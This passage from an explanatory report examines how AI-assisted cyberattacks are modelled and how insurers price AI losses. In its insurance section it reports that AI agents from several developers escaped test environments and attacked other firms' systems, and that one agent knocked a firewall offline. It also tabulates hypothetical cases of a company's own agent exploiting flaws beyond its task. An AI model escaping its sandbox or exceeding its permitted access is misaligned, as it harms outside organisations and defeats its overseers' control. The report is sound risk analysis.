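The average of the human experts' results was also above the middle half of their distribution. A few very high estimates can cause this. If eight experts thought AI would double losses and a ninth thought it would multiply them by 100, the average would be about 13 times the baseline, which none of them believed. The simulated experts' estimates varied less, but they came from five versions of one AI model trained on the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

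Murray and colleagues looked for signs that the human experts knew the limits of their knowledge. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should give a wide range. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. One expert gave a value only a third of the baseline, as if AI would hinder the gang, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. Nobody can yet check how accurate the estimates are, because no data link benchmark results to attackers' success.

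The benchmarks sometimes had little to do with the factor the experts were estimating. For example, the experts had to estimate ransom size from performance on Cybench, which the researchers chose because some of its exercises involve encryption. The researchers acknowledge that ransom size is probably not closely related to either benchmark.

One could instead describe a new AI model to the experts and ask how it would change annual losses. This is simpler, and it lets them consider things that the formula leaves out. But narrow questions about each factor are easier to answer, and they show where experts disagree. If one expert expects losses to double and another expects no change, their answers might show that they disagree only about how many new gangs will form.

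### Results from the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated losses were higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. The largest increase was for amateur phishing, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped people write personal emails and research their targets. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios. For ransomware, AI increased the number of gangs attacking small firms but had little effect on the number attacking large ones.

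Estimated losses fell for ransomware at large firms and for espionage by a leading state. The explanation generated by the simulated experts was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the estimates too. Suppose the baseline range is 1 to 40 gangs, with 10 the most likely number. The PERT distribution from the FAIR example would put the average at (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. If a simulated expert's range is 5 to 15, with 10 still the most likely number, the average falls to 10. Estimated losses then fall by 26%, even though the most likely number of gangs has not changed.

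The models also assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could add a multiplier for the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards. In the ransomware example, AI from late 2025 adds about $158 million a year. If safeguards kept it from 90% of gangs, they would prevent about $142 million of that. A written threshold cannot provide this kind of figure, though $142 million would be too high if the gangs switched to another model.

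The researchers also hold defences constant in the models, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives a similar outlook for the near term. With investment and coordination, AI could strengthen security in the long run, according to the National Academies' *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*. In the same article, Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the report, warns that security will keep getting less attention than deployment unless incentives reward security.

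Both sides also respond to money. In the baseline, each gang takes about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. If AI raised a gang's chance of success to 11%, that would rise to about $3.6 million, which might attract new gangs and persuade more firms to improve their defences. Experts may consider such reactions when they estimate the number of gangs, but the model does not calculate them.

Murray and colleagues do not recommend using their exact numbers for decisions. They think comparisons, such as ranking mitigations by priority, are more useful for now. Even comparisons need care, as the two falling scenarios show.

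### Thresholds as probabilities

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to develop thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which ones influence others, with probabilities for each connection. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but they mainly work in one direction, from benchmark scores to losses. Jackson and colleagues want to combine evidence from benchmarks, red teaming and other sources, and update the estimate as more arrives. They demonstrate the approach on phishing and do not recommend a particular threshold.

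Suppose a developer decides to restrict a model if there is more than a 50% chance that it would at least double successful phishing. She starts at 30%. In a trial, office workers then fall for the model's emails much more often than for those written by people. She thinks this result would have an 80% chance if the model were that dangerous and a 20% chance if it were not. The new probability is

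(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

so she restricts the model. Some months later, email providers report no increase in successful phishing by people who got past the restrictions. If she thinks this had a 30% chance for a dangerous model and a 70% chance otherwise, the probability falls to 42%, and she could lift the restrictions.

A written threshold would have given her no agreed way to weigh the trial against the providers' report. But the 80% and the 20% are judgements, and a colleague who chose 40% instead of 20% would have reached only 46% after the trial and never restricted the model. The 50% threshold depends instead on how much risk society should accept, which data cannot settle.

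### The comparison with nuclear power

Supporters of quantification often point to nuclear power. Until the 1970s, regulators mostly relied on the argument that physical barriers would contain any accident. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its numbers, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew part of its support. But the study had found that fairly small failures contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. In March 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island began with such small failures.

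So the study was useful even though experts disputed its probabilities. It also made analysts write down assumptions that others could check. Regulators eventually adopted numerical goals, such as less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Touzet and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in nuclear and aviation safety to risk modelling.

Confirming that goal directly would require about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, according to the rule of three. Engineers instead calculate the probability of core damage from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which they can test thousands of times. SaferAI's nine steps correspond to those parts, but there are few data on how often attackers fail at each step, because attackers do not publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

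Reactor parts also fail at about the same rates from year to year, so operating experience gradually improves the estimates. Attackers, unlike reactor parts, can learn where defenders think they are weakest and change their plans, so Brown and Cox's criticism of probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism applies to cyberattacks as well. The nuclear example is a good reason to write assumptions down and compare how much different failures contribute to the risk, but it gives less reason to expect that estimates of AI-assisted attacks will become as reliable as those for reactors.

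Touzet and colleagues examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees against some unacceptable events. Such guarantees are hard to give for trained models, so Touzet and colleagues want more research on AI systems that people can prove are safe.

### How quickly the numbers go out of date

SaferAI's baseline uses data from roughly the previous two or three years, but some of its inputs can change greatly in a single year. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment across firms of all sizes fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and recovery costs fell from $2.83 million to $1.53 million. If AI had doubled the number of successful attacks over that year, total losses might hardly have changed, and an analyst who looked only at the total would have missed AI's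 effect.

AI's abilities change even faster. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved at least 55% in late 2025. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%, was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold in a year. Losses may not necessarily grow at the same rate, but the models that SaferAI treated as current in its estimates are now a year old.

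Evidence from real attackers could help keep the estimates current. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100 on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

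The score adds its components instead of multiplying them, so an account still counts if one component is zero or unknown, as when someone builds working malicious software before choosing a victim. Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it means the rise from 33.5% to 56.1% is not a rise in expected losses. Guru and colleagues also say better detection may have contributed to the rise. They selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, all from one developer's users, so the results may not apply to attackers in general.

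Their more important finding is that the older signs of a dangerous attacker are now weak indicators of risk. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of attack techniques had a similar correlation, 0.27. A Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. Unlike those accounts, the group had built software that let Claude carry out most stages of an attack by itself.

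Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. In ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), Bliss says that launching a sophisticated attack used to require a sophisticated attacker. This complicates SaferAI's models, which sort attackers into five levels of skill and resources. If one amateur with an AI agent can do the work of a ten-person gang, the number of professional gangs does not reliably predict the number of attacks, and the ransomware scenario would need a different starting point as well as newer figures.

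Analysts can also use Guru and colleagues' data to decide which steps to model in more detail. About 84% of the banned accounts used Claude to help avoid detection, but only 6.5% used it to move between computers in a victim's network. SaferAI's ransomware model has a separate estimate for moving between computers but none for avoiding detection, so its experts had to consider avoiding detection as part of the other steps. The most common use of AI may not be the one that helps attackers most, but with a separate estimate for avoiding detection, analysts could see how much of the added risk came from AI's help with it.

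## Can losses caused by AI systems be priced?

SaferAI's models estimate what attackers might do with AI. The haulage company's insurer also has to consider what the company's own AI model might do to its customers' bookings, and must set a price before anyone has many years of data on losses. Insurers faced a similar task with cyberattacks in the 1990s. Applying their methods to AI is a practical test of how similar the two risks are.

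### Cover, exclude or stay silent

In RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined how insurers are responding to AI. They reviewed AI incident databases, federal lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings with US state regulators. They sorted insurers by whether their policies exclude AI losses, expressly cover them or do not mention them. One insurer can do all three in different kinds of policy.

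The largest group does not mention AI, according to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026). RAND's researchers read the exclusions directly but identified this group by elimination, so its size is less certain. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay for a loss that fits its general wording, but the insurer and the customer are more likely to dispute the claim.

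Silent policies are also harder to price. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 silent policies with the same wording and expects ordinary claims of $4,000 a year on each. AI mistakes would add $3,000 per policy if a court decided that the wording covers them. The insurer puts the chance of that at 50%, so it charges $5,500. But one ruling would apply to all the policies, so the insurer would either gain or lose $15 million a year, and selling more policies would make the possible gain or loss larger. RAND describes a related danger called legal shock, in which a court or regulator makes many companies liable at once for a common use of AI.

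Insurers can avoid this by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. Insurers may not use the exclusions even when they can. AIG, for example, has the option but says it has no current plans to use it. RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted Verisk's exclusions, and Carrier Management expects their use to remain unclear at least until customers renew their policies.

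Exclusions can cause disputes too. The insurer W.R. Berkley filed one for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the haulage company's policy had that wording and a customer sued over a missed delivery, the insurer might refuse to pay just because the customer alleged that AI had drawn up the schedule. An insurer that excludes AI losses also gets no claims data that it could later use to price them.

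A few insurers explicitly cover AI risks. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. AXA XL covers companies that develop their own AI applications against problems such as tampering with their training data. Coalition offers narrower additional cover, which includes payments that employees make because a deepfake fooled them. Insurers often base such policies on simulated tests of how often a model makes mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

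Tests can replace missing claims data for common errors. Suppose an insurer tries the haulage company's model on 3,000 realistic emails and the model mishandles six. The true error rate is probably between 0.07% and 0.44%. If the company receives 50,000 emails a year and each mistake costs $400, the expected annual loss is $40,000, with a range of about $15,000 to $87,000. An insurer could sell a policy on that basis and correct the price after a year of claims. But the company could pay for a hundred $400 mistakes itself. It has more reason to insure against a faulty update that cancels a week of deliveries, and the test provides almost no information about that risk.

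### Four databases and no loss estimate

Insurers could look at past incidents for losses that tests cannot reveal. In the 2026 paper "Understanding AI risk", Martin Eling, who also helped produce the earlier figures on US cyber insurers' profits, examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he estimated that reported cases were growing by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database. Over five years, cases would multiply by 3.7 at the lower rate and by 11 at the higher.

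Eling warns that this growth also reflects wider use of AI and changes in reporting and in what the databases cover, so insurers should not treat it as an estimate of losses. In another count, the MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, an increase of 59% a year. That count would have risen just as fast without any change in the risk to each company if the number of companies using AI had grown by 30% a year and the share of incidents that reached the database had grown by 22% a year.

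Editors also influence the counts. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 numbered incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 101 between August and October 2025. But the first incident in the 2026 batch happened in March, and Atherton (2025), writing for the same database, notes that some events in the 2025 batch also came to light late. The increase therefore depends partly on when editors processed each case.

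Even a complete list of incidents might not predict insurance claims, because the most common incidents may not be the ones that lead to the most lawsuits. In the incident data that RAND examined, 599 of 713 generative AI incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes, but 150 of 249 generative AI lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusions about causes from the databases. In OECD data, the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for AI systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. Oversight may well prevent injuries, but companies may also use unsupervised systems for more dangerous work. Researchers would need to account for exposure, as they do when comparing firms' cyber defences.

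### How different is AI risk from cyber risk?

Eling argues that insurers should treat AI differently from other cyber risks. An AI system can cause a loss through an inaccurate prediction or a biased decision without anyone breaking into it. Many companies also depend on the same few models, so one failure could affect them all. It may also be unclear who is responsible for a loss.

The first two differences are smaller than they seem, since the CrowdStrike crash had both features. Losses caused by a system that is working as designed are less familiar. CrowdStrike could identify and withdraw a faulty file, but a model that occasionally misreads an email may have no separate fault to remove.

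Developers' limited liability is a stronger reason to treat AI differently. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other developers offer similar terms. If the haulage company pays $20,000 a year for a model that causes a $300,000 loss, it could recover at most $20,000 under such a contract. Its insurer therefore cannot rely on the developer to repay a claim.

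Eling thinks insurers can cover operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, some liability claims, and cyberattacks in which criminals use AI. He thinks it is much harder to insure failures that hit many organisations at once, losses for which responsibility is unclear, and extreme events with few precedents. Cyber insurance has a similar division between common losses and those that are extreme or shared by many organisations, although unclear responsibility is not part of it. He recommends narrow cover, low limits and prices based on scenarios.

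In 2019, Brookings' *How insurance can mitigate AI risks* reported that there were no data or models for estimating the frequency or size of AI losses. Several incident databases now exist, but given Eling's warning, they still do not provide those estimates.

### Losses under other headings

Insurers' own claims would be better evidence, because they show what a loss cost. But *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers cannot yet track claims that involve AI. Allianz Commercial, which insures large companies, found that staff record many of these claims as cyber, product liability, or directors' and officers' liability (cover for lawsuits against a company's managers). Companies may not know that AI was involved, because employees use public AI tools without permission or AI features inside other software.

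This helps explain why businesses ranked AI second among their main risks in Allianz's 2026 survey, though it would not be among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data. The gap may also exist because AI has not yet caused many large losses. Michael Daum of Allianz calls the confirmed losses the tip of the iceberg and expects more claims as AI spreads, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). Nobody can check how large the other losses are until insurers record them. Insurers also stand to gain from concern about AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) mentions industry figures who think similar warnings are overblown and help to sell new policies.

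Allianz divides AI losses into four types:

- In a direct loss, an AI system causes the harm, as when the haulage company's model cancels the wrong delivery.
- In an AI-related loss, AI matters but the harm comes from something around it, such as managers exaggerating what their AI can do.
- In an AI-accelerated loss, criminals use AI to commit fraud or attack computers.
- In an AI-dependency loss, something else goes wrong, but the company's reliance on AI makes the damage worse.

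One of Allianz's cases shows why the last type is hard to record. A large retailer used AI for forecasting, stock and warehouse work, and the platform it ran on went down after a cyber-related outage. Staff went back to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. Daum thinks dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. Putting a figure on that contribution would require estimating how the retailer would have coped if it had never adopted AI.

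Sorting losses by type could still make them easier to price. CSIS argues that generative AI has no stable average loss, citing examples from 812 Canadian dollars for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to the developer Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes them all to systems that produce false content, but the settlement concerned pirated books that Anthropic had used for training, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a fraud in which criminals used deepfakes. Another example, of $110 million, is what a company demanded from Google in a lawsuit, not what Google paid. Losses may vary less within each type, although a few very large ones could still dominate.

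### When an AI agent is the intruder

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instructions. According to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, the incidents caused no reported damage, but they led insurers to ask whether an agent fits their definition of an attacker. Most cyber policies assume a specific security event, such as someone getting into a system without permission.

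The haulage company could suffer similar losses in ways that fit this assumption more or less well:

| Event | Conventional attacker? | Unauthorised access? |
|---|---|---|
| A gang uses AI to steal a password and encrypts the booking server | Yes | Yes |
| A developer's agent escapes from a test and breaks into the server | Unclear | Yes |
| The company's own agent, with permission to fix flaws, exploits one and exposes customer data | No | Unclear |
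| The company's own agent cancels a week of deliveries while working as designed | No | No |

The first event is an ordinary cyber claim. Serene Davis of the insurer QBE told Reuters that cyber policies still apply when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. The last event is the least like an ordinary cyber claim, and some insurers may not count it as a cyber loss.

The second event is difficult because cyber policies distinguish malicious acts from accidents. The server's owner suffers the same intrusion either way, but the developer did not intend it, and a policy may require that someone acted maliciously. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, describes a mixed case from June in which an AI system helping someone break into an Australian energy company knocked a firewall offline. The intruder wanted access and had not asked for an outage. An insurer would have to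 decide whether the outage was part of the attack or an accident during it.

Several companies may also share responsibility. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* points out that one company may develop an agent, another test it and a third use it, and that a break-in by the agent could lead to claims under cyber, product liability and professional liability policies at once. Each insurer could argue that another should pay.

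Insurers have mostly responded by clarifying their cyber policies instead of adding exclusions. Clearer wording defines which losses they cover, but insurers still need to know how often agents will cause such losses and how much those losses will cost. The summer's incidents are weak evidence of either frequency or cost. They began in tests, so their frequency may not apply to ordinary use, and they caused no reported damage that could indicate the size of a claim.

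### What a better record would fix

Allianz is working on a way to code claims by cause across all kinds of policy. Its four types could help insurers combine their records, provided they all classify difficult cases in the same way. Some cases will inevitably fit more than one type. The AI Incident Database, for example, files an attack that involves AI agents under either ordinary failures or hostile use, depending on the case's main features.

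Insurance claims alone would miss losses below the deductible, uninsured losses and near misses. CSIS proposes that NIST run an incident database modelled on the one US pilots and air traffic controllers use to report safety problems. Reports of near misses would show which failures to look for, but they would be as incomplete as reports of cyber incidents if companies withheld them.

Insurers also need to know how much their customers use AI. Two haulage companies might each have one policy and one AI mistake a year, but if one company's model handles 1,000 emails and the other's handles a million, their error rates differ by a factor of a thousand. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, points out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but not what for. Questionnaires soon go out of date. CyberCube therefore recommends frequent checks from inside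 the business, with the customer's consent.

Without such checks, insurers may attract mostly high-risk customers. Suppose half of all applicants have expected AI losses of $10,000 a year and the other half $50,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart might charge everyone $30,000 a year. If the lower-risk companies find this too expensive and only the others buy, the insurer loses an average of $20,000 a year on each policy. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, companies that had already had serious AI incidents were more interested in cover, which suggests this problem could arise.

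With these changes, insurers could probably price common mistakes much better, but models would still change faster than claims arrive. If a lawsuit takes three years to settle, the insurer learns the cost of a mistake made by a model that few customers still use. Prices also depend on attackers, who may switch methods, and on courts, which may decide that a common practice is illegal.

Better records would not settle the chance of a disastrous failure of a shared model either. If insurers had three years of complete records with no such event, the yearly chance could still be as high as 63% by the usual 95% standard, even if the models had not changed in that time. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. The expected loss would be $1 billion a year if that happened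 once in 100 years, but $100 million a year if it happened once in 1,000 years. An insurer cannot determine which of these to charge for from the damage estimate alone.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because policies that don't mention AI already cover some AI liability and dedicated cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They may be right about the market, since insurers can sell AI policies without estimating the worst losses if they set low limits, as they do with cyber policies. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop for catastrophic AI losses, similar to the one for nuclear accidents. Private insurers could then offer more cover for ordinary losses, but the government would take on the risk they could not price.
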